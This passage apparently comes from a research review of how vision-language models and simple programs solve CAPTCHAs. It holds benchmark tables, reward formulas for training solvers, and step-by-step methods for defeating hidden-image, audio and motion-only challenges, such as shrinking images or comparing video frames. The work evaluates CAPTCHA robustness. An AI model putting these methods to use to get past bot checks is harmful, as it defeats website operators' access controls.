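| Dart Count | Find the dartboard with a given total | 0.0 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 98.0 |
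| Image Matching | Find the picture of the same kind of thing | 0.0 | 98.2 | 98.5 | 99.0 |
| Coordinates | Find the chart with a figure in a given seat | 0.0 | 96.6 | 99.9 | 98.5 |
| Click Order | Click distorted symbols in order | 0.0 | 93.2 | 90.1 | 97.5 |
| Rotation Match | Turn a picture to match a pointing hand | 0.0 | 91.5 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| Object Match | Find the scene with a given number of objects | 0.5 | 89.1 | 91.5 | 95.5 |
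| Unusual Detection | Pick out animals made of two species | 0.0 | 85.1 | 85.7 | 83.5 |
| Path Finder | Match a spot on a plan to a 3D view | 0.0 | 71.9 | 72.9 | 100.0 |
| Connect Icon | Find the picture that links the same two icons | 0.0 | 71.7 | 76.8 | 98.5 |
| Geometry Click | Click a named object in a 3D scene | 0.0 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 96.5 |
| Pick Area | Click inside the largest region | 35.5 | 59.8 | 60.6 | 97.5 |
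| Bingo | Swap two tiles to complete a line | 0.0 | 56.8 | 56.3 | 100.0 |
| Image Recognition | Select all photographs of a named class | 0.0 | 56.8 | 60.3 | 65.5 |
| Slide Puzzle | Drag a piece into its gap | 0.0 | 42.2 | 43.9 | 99.5 |
| Place Dot | Click the far end of a path | 0.0 | 16.1 | 20.1 | 100.0 |
| Patch Select | Select every grid cell an object occupies | 0.0 | 9.6 | 10.4 | 73.5 |
| Dice Count | Add up all the dice | 0.0 | 5.7 | 7.3 | 83.0 |

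The bottom four puzzle types account for three-fifths of the gap between the fine-tuned model and people, for different reasons. Place Dot requires a click within 12.5 pixels of the right point. GPT-5.4 passed 88.5% of these puzzles without fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model's low score reflects its own weakness, and the puzzle offers little protection. No system passed more than 12.5% of Patch Select puzzles. Salman and Bicakci had also found a VLM too imprecise for this kind of puzzle. In Dice Count, the fine-tuned model submitted an answer only 54.4% of the time, so its score understates how well it counts.

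Slide Puzzle looks much weaker when the model can retry. Given five attempts at each puzzle, the fine-tuned model solved 91.0% of them at least once. Five attempts also raised its success rate on Bingo from 56.8% to 92.5%. The model can find the answer in both, but not reliably on a single attempt.

The two types that held up best against every system were also hard for people, who failed more than a quarter of the Patch Select puzzles and took a median of 31 seconds on Dice Count. A solver success rate of 5.7% is still well above the 1% at which many researchers consider a test broken.

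Some of the high scores may overstate the model's ability. Zhang and colleagues found pictures that appear in both the training and test puzzles in six puzzle types. In Image Matching, 276 of the 282 test pictures had also appeared in training, though in different puzzles. Reuse can't explain all the high scores, because the model also scored slightly above people on Unusual Detection, where the two sets share no pictures.

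Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 69.2% of the same puzzles without any training on them, almost as many as the fine-tuned model. On this test, an attacker who trains a small model therefore gains little accuracy over renting a large one, but pays less per challenge.

### The verifier's verdict as reward

Fine-tuning teaches a model to copy recorded solutions. In reinforcement learning the model tries puzzles itself, and training makes the more successful behaviour more likely. Zhang and colleagues used a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same puzzle 16 times, and each attempt receives a reward r. The method then scores each attempt against the group:

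A = (r − average of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training raises the probability of the actions in attempts with a positive A and lowers it for those with a negative A. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The successes have an A of about +1.73 and the failures about −0.58. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The researchers therefore selected 2,643 puzzles that the fine-tuned model had solved in some but not all of five attempts.

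A bare verdict of right or wrong would treat a near miss like a wild guess, so the reward also gives partial credit. Let p be the progress towards the solution, from 0 to 1, and f the share of the 15 turns used. The reward, which never drops below zero, is:

- 1 − 0.03f for a correct submission;
- 0.3p − 0.03f for a wrong one, plus 0.05 if p is at least 0.5;
- 0.3p(1 − 0.5f) − 0.03f if the model never submits.

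With p = 0.8 and six turns used, a correct answer earns 0.988, a wrong submission 0.278, and no submission 0.18. Submitting always earns at least as much as not submitting. The reward's details respond to shortcuts that appeared during training. When any submission earned the bonus, the model could take one low-effort action and submit immediately. When long attempts carried no penalty, it could keep acting until its turns ran out.

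The extra training raised the average by only 1.2 points, and one update took 6 to 10 hours. Sixteen of the 20 types improved, while Click Order fell by 3.1 points.

*CaptchaMind* reports a much larger effect. A seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 8,000 generated puzzles of eight types reached 68.1%, and reinforcement learning on another 8,000 raised that to 82.9%. Nearly half of the increase came from puzzles that ask for all images of a named object, where the score rose from 14% to 71%. The final model had also trained on twice as many puzzles, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

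*CaptchaMind* rewards the model for locating the relevant parts of the image as well as for the outcome. Before it acts, the model draws boxes around the regions it considers relevant. A box counts as correct if its overlap with a true region exceeds 80% of the total area the two cover, and the model earns the reward for finding at least half of the regions. *CaptchaMind* uses this reward only for the two challenge types on which the fine-tuned model had scored below 50%. Without it, the score fell from 71% to 56% on one type and from 71% to 54.5% on the other.

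They also found that the model solved 16% of puzzles when it had marked fewer than a fifth of the relevant regions and about 90% when it had marked more than three-fifths. They conclude that whether the model solves a puzzle depends on finding these regions. The figures alone can't establish that, since a clear, uncluttered puzzle is easier both to mark and to solve. The experiment that removed the reward is better evidence for their conclusion.

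Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning reached only 25.6%, because a model that almost never succeeds gets very little reward to learn from. Stark and colleagues' network likewise needed labelled images before it could learn from its own correct answers.

Both reward schemes use information that a live CAPTCHA does not reveal. An operator's verifier only accepts or rejects an answer, without showing that a puzzle piece is 80% of the way to its gap or that a box encloses the right icon. An attacker can get such rewards only from an imitation generator, so the attack depends on how closely the generated challenges match the real ones.

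### One adapter for each type

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *MCA-Bench*, trained a separate set of adapters for each of 20 tasks, using more than 180,000 training examples in total. All the adapters share one frozen seven-billion-parameter model, and the system uses a label on each challenge to choose which set to load. The model predicts an answer or a mouse path without operating a live page, so a missed button press can't lower its score.

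After training, the model passed more than 96% of challenges in several tasks, including 98.5% of those with distorted words. But it passed only 2.5% of challenges that required clicking three numbers that add up to a given total, and 1.5% of those that required clicking the two misplaced tiles in a nine-piece jigsaw. People passed about 80% of the challenges in each of these two tasks.

A comparison with the untrained model, allowing two attempts at each challenge, shows how uneven the benefit was:

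| Task | Untrained | Trained | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted words | 2.0% | 98.5% | 88.5% |
| Letters clicked in sequence | 34.0% | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| Brightest and darkest star | 22.0% | 66.5% | 96.5% |
| Sliding block | 10.0% | 36.5% | 98.0% |
| Classic distorted characters | 2.5% | 32.5% | 93.0% |
| Three numbers with a given sum | 1.0% | 2.5% | 95.5% |
| Misplaced jigsaw tiles | 1.0% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

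Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to the demands of physical interaction and multi-step reasoning. Low resolution may also have contributed, because small characters and tile edges can blur in the 224-by-224-pixel images the model saw. After fine-tuning on 500 real challenges, Ye and colleagues' small network scored far above 32.5% on most of the text tests it faced. The tests differ, but a general model is evidently not always the attacker's best choice for plain text.

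The scores may also be slightly too high for targets with irregular outlines, because Wu and colleagues accept any click inside a rectangle around the target. Zhang and colleagues graded the same clicks from one general agent on Pick Area under two rules. The pass rate was 33.0% when the click had to land on the region itself and 77.5% when it could land anywhere in the surrounding rectangle.

### Familiar types in a new style

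An operator can keep a type of puzzle but change its artwork and layout. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), a public benchmark built to test general agents, can be used to measure how much this would help, because it has the same 20 puzzle types as *CaptchaArena* but different pictures and pages.

Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned model fell from 70.5% on its own test puzzles to 47.2% on these. Its scores on Unusual Detection dropped from 85.1% to 16.7% and on Geometry Click from 68.2% to 5.0%, although a person would regard them as the same puzzles. The figures for individual types are rough because each type had only 20 or 30 puzzles. The drop may be partly because each type has a fixed page layout in the training data, so training did not require the model to handle other layouts.

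Reinforcement learning helped more here than on the original test, raising the average by 3.8 points to 51.0%. *CaptchaMind* shows the same pattern more strongly. Its model passed 66.2% of 151 puzzles from *Open CaptchaWorld* with reinforcement learning and 29.8% without, though all the puzzles were of types it had trained on. A plausible reason is that copying recorded solutions also teaches accidental habits, such as clicking where a button usually is, whereas reinforcement learning rewards only what works. The doubled training set may also account for some of the difference.

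The *CaptchaMind* model also passed 71 of 100 challenges that the researchers had captured from live websites and labelled by hand. When the researchers showed real and generated challenges to 50 volunteers, the volunteers told them apart 51% of the time, no better than guessing. This is limited evidence that the generated challenges match real ones, because a solver can depend on details that people never notice, such as the exact letter spacing that mattered to Le and colleagues' text solver.

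### Types the model has never met

Zhang and colleagues tested their models on Halligan, a collection of 2,600 puzzles taken from real websites. None of its 26 puzzle types appears in their training data. The base model solved 0.9% of the puzzles, the fine-tuned model 13.6%, and the version with reinforcement learning 20.0%.

Much of this improvement again came from learning the procedure for completing a puzzle. The share of puzzles for which the model submitted an answer rose from 12.6% to 53.4% and then to 66.9%. About 70% of the gain from reinforcement learning came from three puzzle types. On one of them, a text test by the Russian company Yandex, the model went from 3% to 70%. None of the 20 training types involves typing letters, so the model could probably read the text already and had only lacked a reliable way to finish the task.

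Almost nothing the model learned transferred to other types. It scored 2% on reCAPTCHA v2, even though its Image Recognition training puzzles used photographs from a public set of reCAPTCHA images. It scored 5% on hCaptcha and 0% on a puzzle in which the user completes a row on a game board.

*CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* made a more deliberate attempt at transfer. The researchers chose seven CAPTCHA types meant to exercise widely shared skills, such as reading text under noise, dragging, precise clicking and recognising objects. Their generator varies colours, fonts, spacing and the submission method between puzzles so that the model can't rely on a fixed layout. They trained models of 8 and 32 billion parameters, named ReCAP, on about 150,000 solved puzzles and 73,000 examples of ordinary computer use.

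Another 10,000 examples train the model to recover from mistakes. In each, a weaker model attempts a puzzle and fails, and a stronger model, which has the answer, writes out how to notice and correct the error.

The written reasoning in such examples is much longer than the action, so ordinary training would concentrate on the prose. In an example with 300 words of reasoning and 20 of action, the action would supply only about 6% of the training signal. ReCAP's training averages the two parts separately and gives each half the weight:

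L = −½ × (average log-probability of the reasoning) − ½ × (average log-probability of the action).

On new puzzles of the seven types, the larger model's pass rate rose from roughly 30% to over 80%. It also improved substantially on a benchmark of 26 real-world variants, but the paper calls the transfer "mixed". Zhang and colleagues point out that the trained models did worse than the untrained ones on some unseen types. Fine-tuning can therefore damage skills the general model already had. A likely reason is that the model applies a learned routine to a puzzle that only looks similar.

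| Model | Types in training | Own test puzzles | Known types in a new style | Unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, fine-tuned | 20 | 70.5% | 47.2% | 13.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, with reinforcement learning | 20 | 71.7% | 51.0% | 20.0% |
| *CaptchaMind*, fine-tuned | 8 | 68.1% | 29.8% | No result given |
| *CaptchaMind*, with reinforcement learning | 8 | 82.9% | 66.2% | No result given |
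| ReCAP, 32 billion parameters | 7 | Over 80% | No separate result | Better overall, worse on some types |
| Wu and colleagues | 20, one adapter set each | 1.5–99.5% | Not tested | Not tested |

*CaptchaMind* claims strong generalisation to unseen tasks and describes a training run that left out one of its eight types, but gives no score for that run. Wu and colleagues' adapters can't transfer to new types by design, because each type needs its own trained adapters. MirrorCAPTCHA, another 2026 project, trained one model on 370,000 generated examples, and its evaluation covers 18 types. According to Zhang and colleagues, its examples contain only the answers and the places to click, without the intermediate steps.

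On this evidence, switching to a new CAPTCHA type still hinders the attacker considerably, but the protection is partial and probably short-lived. A pass rate of 13.6% on unseen types is enough for many kinds of abuse. Once the attacker can imitate the new type, a few hundred training puzzles may be enough, since 600 per type produced a pass rate above 85% on half of the types in *CaptchaArena*.

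### Adapting the task instead of the model

An attacker can also change how a model receives the puzzle, without fine-tuning the model. *CaptchaAgent* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with large commercial models. (It is unrelated to Zhang and colleagues' trained model of the same name.) The model must first list what is in the scene, count the objects exactly, and map their rough positions in text characters. It then looks again at a magnified part of the image and checks whether it would choose the same action if the picture were shifted or its colours swapped. On *Open CaptchaWorld*, this raised the pass rate by 21.3 to 25.8 percentage points over a commercial browser agent that used the same models.

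Qi, He and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER Strike*, trained only the object detector. It lists the shape, colour, position and orientation of every object, and an off-the-shelf language model uses the list to identify the object the instruction refers to. The system passed up to 93.2% of challenges from six commercial providers. The detector's training images came from the same six providers, so the result does not show how well the system would work on challenges from others.

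In *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM*, Fehrensen and Hubler (August 2026) tested four off-the-shelf model versions on challenges from darknet sites. In one type, the user has to turn the inner disc of a round picture back into place. When asked for the angle in steps of 45 degrees, GPT-4o and both versions of Grok 4.20 each got one of ten puzzles right, about the same as guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro got five or seven of the ten right, depending on its reasoning setting.

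Fehrensen and Hubler then had a program turn the disc to each of the eight possible positions and asked the models to pick the picture that looked right. Scores rose to between five and eight out of ten. The models were evidently better at recognising a correct alignment than at working out the rotation that would produce it.

Similar trouble appeared in the other two types. One asks the user to click the only open circle among closed ones. Grok described the right circle but gave coordinates too far away to count. The other asks for the numbers of the squares that contain insects. Grok without reasoning found an insect in the "middle row, left" but called that square 5 instead of 4. Like the untrained model in *CaptchaArena*, Grok could fail a challenge after identifying the answer correctly.

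Each test used only ten puzzles, so the exact rates are unreliable. A solver that passes seven out of ten could have a true pass rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Gemini solved only one more puzzle after the change, rising from seven to eight, but the other models rose from one to between five and seven, which is harder to attribute to chance. The researchers used GPT-4o, already an old model by then, because newer OpenAI models no longer let them fix the setting that controls randomness.

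A conventional program solved all ten rotation puzzles without a language model, in about 6 milliseconds each. It measures how sharply the brightness changes along the edge of the disc, a(φ), and along the ring around it, b(φ), where φ is the angle. It then picks the rotation θ that gives the largest sum of a(φ) × b(φ + θ), which is where the two edges match best. When the researchers gave the models this program as a tool, GPT-4o and Grok used its answers and also solved all ten. Gemini solved eight, because it detected small misalignments in the original pictures and rejected two correct answers.

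## Tests of hidden-image and altered-speech challenges

Some designers have responded to capable solvers by basing CAPTCHAs on signals that people perceive easily and general models miss. They hide one picture inside another, reduce speech to a few tones, or form letters from keyboard symbols. Off-the-shelf models fail almost all of these challenges. There is much less evidence about adaptive attackers, and most of it comes from similar pictures and sounds rather than the CAPTCHAs themselves.

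### A picture inside a scene

*IllusionCAPTCHA* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2025) hides a word or a familiar object in the broad light and dark areas of a generated scene, such as a forest. The method starts with a base picture of a short word, such as "sun", or of something well known, such as the Eiffel Tower. An image generator then draws a scene from a prompt such as "huge forest", while ControlNet, an add-on that makes the generator follow the layout of a given picture, keeps the light and dark areas roughly where they are in the base picture. The program draws 50 versions and keeps the one that a similarity measure rates as least like the base picture, on the assumption that it will be the hardest for machines.

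The user picks one of four descriptions. One names the hidden content, another repeats the prompt used to generate the visible scene, and the other two describe that scene in detail without mentioning the hidden content. Models tend to describe pictures at length, so a description such as "a vast forest filled with birds" should lure them. The question also asks for the "true and detailed" answer, which is meant to give people a hint and steer models further towards a long description.

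Ding and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 30 images. The models first had to name the hidden content exactly, so "bridge" did not count if the image hid a particular bridge. Both failed every time, with or without instructions to reason step by step. When they had to choose among four options, both picked the wrong description they were meant to pick every time, even on a second attempt.

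Of 23 human participants, 20 (reported as 86.95%) passed at the first attempt and two more at the second. Participants failed mainly because they recognised a television character but did not know its name. In the same paper's test of existing image CAPTCHAs, only 30.43% of participants passed at the first attempt.

Thirty images are too few to rule out a pass rate useful to an attacker. A solver that passes 5% of challenges would fail 30 in a row about one time in five, and a test is usually considered broken at a pass rate of 1%. Random guessing among four options would pass 25% of challenges, and the models did worse only because the lure led them to wrong answers.

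An attacker who knows the design could use the lure to find the right answer. Three of the options describe the visible scene, so a model could pick the one that doesn't without seeing the hidden picture. Ding and colleagues did not test this attack. Wrong options that name other possible hidden objects would prevent it.

Newer general models still have trouble with hidden images. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 VLMs on 12 kinds of picture that people understand by taking in the whole, including hidden words, hidden animals and animals drawn in keyboard symbols. The models averaged 18.68%, compared with 66.43% for people. The models recognised 78.39% of ordinary animal photographs, so their main difficulty was not a lack of knowledge about animals.

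Pu and colleagues also built a prototype CAPTCHA from these pictures. On 16 challenges, people passed 66.07% of the time and three VLMs passed 20.83%. The gap is clear, but the prototype is a poor CAPTCHA because a third of human attempts fail and an untrained model passes one time in five. Requiring two passes in a row would cut the models' pass rate to about 4%, but it would also cut people's to about 44%.

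### Blurring and shrinking the picture

A hidden shape survives blurring because it is much larger than the details around it. Suppose one row of a picture has twelve pixels with these brightness values:

20, 80, 20, 80, 60, 120, 60, 120, 20, 80, 20, 80.

The rapid jumps of 60 are the texture of the scene. The four middle pixels are also 40 brighter on average than the rest, and this is the hidden shape. Shrinking the row to half its length, by averaging each pair of pixels, gives:

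50, 50, 90, 90, 50, 50.

The texture has disappeared and the shape remains. Blurring has a similar effect but keeps the picture's size, because it replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings. Too much averaging destroys the shape as well. For example, averaging all twelve pixels leaves a single grey value of about 63. The right strength therefore depends on the size of the hidden shape. The method also doesn't work on shapes visible only in motion, such as those in SpookyBench, because it needs a difference within a still picture.

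Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, tested whether shrinking 112 pictures helped eleven VLMs recognise the words or objects hidden in them. They made the pictures with ControlNet, as IllusionCAPTCHA does. At the original size of 512 to 1,440 pixels on a side, the models recognised between 0% and 5.36% of the hidden content, and asking them directly whether the right answer was in the picture raised the best score to only 10.71%. When Li and colleagues shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels on a side, the same models recognised between 91% and 100%, without any training. Changing the brightness and contrast hardly helped.

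*SMSP* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder set of pictures, which hide digits, letters and Chinese characters of different sizes. Its method filters out fine detail, then shrinks the picture. In a picture 1,000 pixels wide, the strongest filter keeps only patterns that repeat up to 6 times across the width, and the mildest keeps those that repeat up to 25 times. The model receives the original and three copies processed at different strengths.

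The table gives the percentage of hidden characters that each model recognised in realistic scenes.

| Model | Original picture only | With processed copies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.3 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2 | 56.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 41.9 |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.9 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.8 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 4.4 | 82.4 |

Ten people recognised 99.0% of the same characters without any processing, so the models still did much worse than people. But even the lowest score in the right-hand column would be enough to defeat a CAPTCHA.

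A designer could try to resist blurring by varying the size of the hidden shape. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.1% on large characters and 47.0% on small ones with only the strongest processing, and 15.1% and 88.0% with only the mildest. Sending all three copies mostly overcomes this defence, raising the score to at least 77% at every size while increasing the time per picture only from 1.08 to 1.43 seconds.

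### Training a recogniser on hidden pictures

Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory VQA*, came closer to an adaptive attack by training models on hidden pictures. They also used a variant of ControlNet to hide digits, clothing or animals in generated scenes. The models had to choose among ten classes and "no illusion", so random guessing would score about 9%.

They fine-tuned several models, including CLIP, which scores how well a picture matches a caption, and LLaVA, a larger VLM. For LLaVA they used low-rank adapters because their hardware could not handle full fine-tuning. The table shows the percentage of test pictures that each model classified correctly.

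| Hidden content | Training pictures | CLIP, untrained | CLIP, fine-tuned | LLaVA, untrained | LLaVA, fine-tuned | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3,960 | 15.3 | 91.8 | 9.0 | 40.1 | 96.7 |
| Clothing | 3,300 | 13.9 | 83.9 | 9.0 | 12.8 | 74.6 |
| Animals | 3,300 | 42.6 | 94.4 | 13.9 | 32.7 | 93.0 |

CLIP reached roughly human accuracy after three passes through a few thousand pictures on a single modest GPU. LLaVA gained much less.

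Blurring helped the models that had not learned to recognise the hidden shape. It raised untrained CLIP's score from 42.6% to 85.5% on animals and fine-tuned LLaVA's from 32.7% to 87.9%. It lowered fine-tuned CLIP's score from 94.4% to 88.7%, probably because the model had learned to ignore the texture and the blur only removed useful detail.

The test pictures came from the same generator as the training pictures and showed the same ten classes, so these scores give little evidence of how well the model would recognise hidden objects it wasn't trained on. IllusionCAPTCHA has a wider range of possible answers, but it gives the solver four options, which supply the names that some human participants lacked.

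No published study appears to have tried blurring or shrinking IllusionCAPTCHA's own challenges, or fine-tuning a model on them. They might be somewhat harder than the pictures in these experiments, because the designers keep the version least similar to the base picture. But people must still be able to recognise the coarse shape, and an attacker can use the same kind of generator to produce training examples. On this evidence, even the simplest preprocessing would probably soon defeat IllusionCAPTCHA.

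### Speech reduced to a few tones

Ziqi Ding, who led the work on IllusionCAPTCHA, also led the design of an audio counterpart, IllusionAudio. Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models*, based it on sine-wave speech. The shape of the mouth and throat strengthens some of the many frequencies in a voice. These strengthened frequencies, called formants, change as the speaker moves from one sound to the next. The two lowest formants are near 300 and 2,300 hertz in "ee", and near 700 and 1,100 hertz in "ah".

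Sine-wave speech replaces the voice with a few pure tones that follow the formants, and it preserves the overall rise and fall in loudness. It sounds more like whistling than talking, but listeners can still follow it because the movement of the tones carries much of the information that distinguishes words. Speech recognisers normally rely on a richer mix of frequencies, most of which sine-wave speech removes.

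To make a challenge, a text-to-speech program produces clips of up to two seconds, and a second program converts them into tones. A further step reduces the number of sound samples per second by a random factor, which discards information and makes the original speech harder to reconstruct. The user hears a clean recording and then picks the altered clip that contains the same words.

Ding and colleagues tested three audio-language models, which take sound and text as input: Qwen-Audio-Chat, SeaLLMs-Audio-7B and Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct. They also tested two speech recognisers, GPT-4o-Transcript and its smaller version, and passed the transcripts to GPT-4o to work out the answer. None of the five solved any of the 30 challenges. The same systems solved between 70% and 97% of Google's audio challenges, depending on the model and the prompt.

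The study had 63 human participants, 36 of them visually impaired, and reported a 100% pass rate at the first attempt. Three people tried each challenge, and the researchers recorded the highest number of attempts any of them needed. This strict measure makes the result strong for a study of this size. However, the participants received a short training session beforehand, which website visitors might skip.

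The result also depended heavily on the clean recording. Without it, 96.67% of the results fell into the category of more than three attempts. People could follow the tones easily only when they already knew which words to listen for.

A solver that has the clean recording can look for the clip that matches it without understanding the altered speech. The conversion preserves the rise and fall in loudness and the rough movement of the formants, so a program could compare these features directly. The paper does not report such a test.

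The paper does report a much simpler attack that uses only the clips' average loudness. When Ding and colleagues switched off the random reduction in samples, the loudness program passed every challenge, while all five models still failed every one. With the reduction switched on, the program passed none. The models' failure had not revealed the shortcut, just as testing an earlier text CAPTCHA with an off-the-shelf character recogniser had not revealed that pixel counts identified its letters.

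A score of exactly zero is also odd for a test with few options. If each challenge had four clips and one right answer, a solver guessing at random would fail 30 in a row about once in 5,600 runs of that length. Some challenges may allow several choices, which would make guessing harder. Otherwise, the models probably gave unusable answers or consistently chose a wrong clip, and an attacker might be able to correct either problem without improving the models' ability to interpret audio.

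Ding and colleagues excluded attackers who fine-tune a model on sine-wave speech. They acknowledge that such an attacker might be able to train a specialised recogniser, and suggest changing the transformation regularly or combining it with other signals. Training data would be easy to produce, because a text-to-speech program can supply the spoken words and the conversion method is public. Their experiments therefore don't show whether IllusionAudio would resist a trained solver.

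Results on other kinds of degraded speech vary widely, even for off-the-shelf models. In the same study, the five systems solved only 3% to 30% of challenges that imitated a noisy telephone line, a far lower share than for Google's distorted speech. The amount of degradation is evidently a poor guide to how well a model will perform, and these scores do not measure how well one would perform after training on the particular distortion.

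### ASCII art and overlapping voices

In April 2026, *Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) proposed two more challenges that rely on human perception. One shows letters and digits as ASCII art, with each character formed from keyboard symbols. In the other, several voices speak at once, and the listener answers a question about one of them.

For the ASCII version, Chong generated 500 strings of 7 to 15 characters in more than 50 fonts and gave them, as text or as images, to models including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3 Flash read 0.16% of the strings correctly when given images, and every other score was zero.

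Chong suggests different causes for the two kinds of input. A language model receives text as a single sequence of chunks, so it can lose track of which symbols stand above one another. A vision model receives the layout intact, but may respond to the sharp edges of the small symbols and miss the large letter they form.

The length of the strings contributed to the low scores. Gemini's answers were on average 55.48% similar to the right string. If that were its accuracy on each character, it would read about 0.15% of eleven-character strings correctly. Higher accuracy per character could therefore raise the pass rate sharply, to about 31% at 90% per character.

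General models are also much better at recognising whole pictures in ASCII art. In *ASCIIBench* (2025), GPT-4o classified 77.5% of the pictures correctly when given them as images and 75.6% when given them as text. Choosing a category for a picture is much easier than reading a long string without an error, but the result shows that models can perceive some shapes made of symbols.

Chong did not measure how well people read the strings, and cites only anecdotal evidence that they find them easy. He did not train a solver either. He expects that fine-tuning would eventually break the ASCII version if a website adopted it, and says he knows of no reason it should be fundamentally hard for vision models.

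*ASCIIEval* (2024) describes the closest training experiment, in which an eight-billion-parameter language model was fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions about ASCII art supplied only as text. Accuracy fell from 28.28% to 26.23% after ordinary fine-tuning, but reached 35.66% when the training examples also included written explanations from a stronger model. The ASCII art formed pictures rather than strings of characters.

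Chong's generator uses a public software library, so an attacker could do better by training a small image network on its output, as other researchers did for distorted text. Even a solver without training might do better, because each font draws a given letter in much the same way every time. It could compare the challenge with stored copies of the letters, the method that once solved 99% of Yahoo's word challenges. Neither approach appears to have been tested on Chong's challenges.

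Chong hopes that solving ASCII art will take enough computation to deter attackers even if models improve. Gemini 3 Pro spent more than 145 seconds on one simple example and got only one character right. The computation required would not deter an attacker who used a small trained network or a matching program.

The overlapping-voice version made the models less accurate but did not stop them. Each challenge plays a spoken question with five possible answers and mixes in two other clips at a lower volume. Three models answered between 46% and 75% of questions correctly from clean audio, and between 27% and 48% from the mixture. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, which is already too often for a single question to serve as a CAPTCHA. The worst model lost most of its advantage over guessing, but a website would still let through nearly half of the best model's attempts.

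Chong nevertheless considers audio the better long-term prospect, because signal-processing researchers have worked on separating voices for decades and still find it hard. That research has also produced specialised programs for the task, but he tested only general models, so his results do not show how well the challenge would resist a solver that separates the voices first. An audio challenge also takes about two seconds to generate, compared with 0.011 seconds for ASCII art, which makes it harder for a busy website to produce on demand.

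## Tests of challenges visible only in motion

Blurring exposes a hidden picture because the picture is in the still image. In a video, a designer can leave the shape out of every frame, so that people see it only while the video plays. Off-the-shelf models score zero, or little better than guessing, on such videos. But a simple program that compares neighbouring frames can recover many of the shapes, and attackers had used movement against a deployed video CAPTCHA by 2012.

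### A shape that no frame contains

Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Time Blindness*, introduced SpookyBench, a set of 451 videos that look like television static when paused. To make most of them, a program starts with a mask, the silhouette of a word or an object. It also creates two random patterns of black and white speckles. Pixels inside the mask show one pattern and pixels outside show the other. As the video plays, the two patterns slide in opposite directions while the mask stays where it is. If v is the speed and h the height of the picture, the pixel in column x and row y of frame t is

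F(x, y, t) = N₁(x, (y + vt) mod h) inside the mask,

F(x, y, t) = N₂(x, (y − vt) mod h) outside it.

The "mod h" means that noise leaving at one edge comes back at the opposite edge. A single frame shows no outline because the noise looks the same inside and outside the shape. People see the shape in the video because human vision groups things that move together, a principle psychologists call common fate. For 57 videos of moving scenes, the program instead moves the noise in the parts of the scene nearest the camera and keeps it still elsewhere.

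Six people identified about 98% of the videos. None of the 29 video-language models in the results, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified any. A model with a true pass rate of 1% would fail every video in only about one in 90 such runs.

A row of twelve pixels shows how a program can find the shape. The shape covers pixels 5 to 8. The noise inside it moves one pixel left per frame, and the noise outside moves one pixel right. White is 1 and black is 0.

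| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Frame 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fits a move to the right | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Fits a move to the left | – | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | – | ✓ |
| Fits no movement | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | – |

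The attacker sees only the two frames and computes the other rows. If the noise at a pixel moved right, the pixel's colour in frame 2 must equal its left-hand neighbour's colour in frame 1. (The left-hand neighbour of pixel 1 is pixel 12.) If the noise moved left, the pixel's colour in frame 2 must equal its right-hand neighbour's colour in frame 1.

Pixels 1 to 4 and 9 to 12 match a move to the right, and pixels 5 to 8, which form the shape, match a move to the left. Pixels 6 and 12 match both directions because two random pixels agree half the time, but their neighbours show which direction is correct. Assuming no movement gives only scattered matches.

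Comparing more frames removes the accidental matches. A pixel well inside either region fits the correct shift every time and a wrong shift half the time, so a wrong shift fits in all ten of ten comparisons with probability 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The edges stay slightly uncertain because noise that was not in the previous frame appears there. In the example, pixels 8 and 9 received such noise and fitted the correct shift by chance.

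A full-sized video needs the same test in two dimensions. Trying every shift of up to ten pixels in each direction takes 441 comparisons per pair of frames, or about 230 million pixel checks at SpookyBench's resolution of 960 by 540. An ordinary computer can do this easily, and the method needs no training. It produces a silhouette, which a conventional solver can then try to read.

The method needs frames that are close together in time. The shape in the example is four pixels wide, so after four frames it contains none of the noise it showed at first. A program that used only every fourth frame would have nothing to match.

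### MVCAP and its general-purpose attackers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time*, turned the effect into a CAPTCHA in September 2026. (They are not the group behind *CaptchaArena*.) Their Motion Vision CAPTCHA, or MVCAP, plays a three-second video in a loop and asks the user to choose one of six answers. It has three levels, with 200 challenges each:

- **Coherent motion.** The dots inside a four-character string drift one way and the dots around it drift the other way.
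- **Structural motion.** A three-dimensional object, such as a car or a planter, rotates while the dots on it and behind it drift differently.
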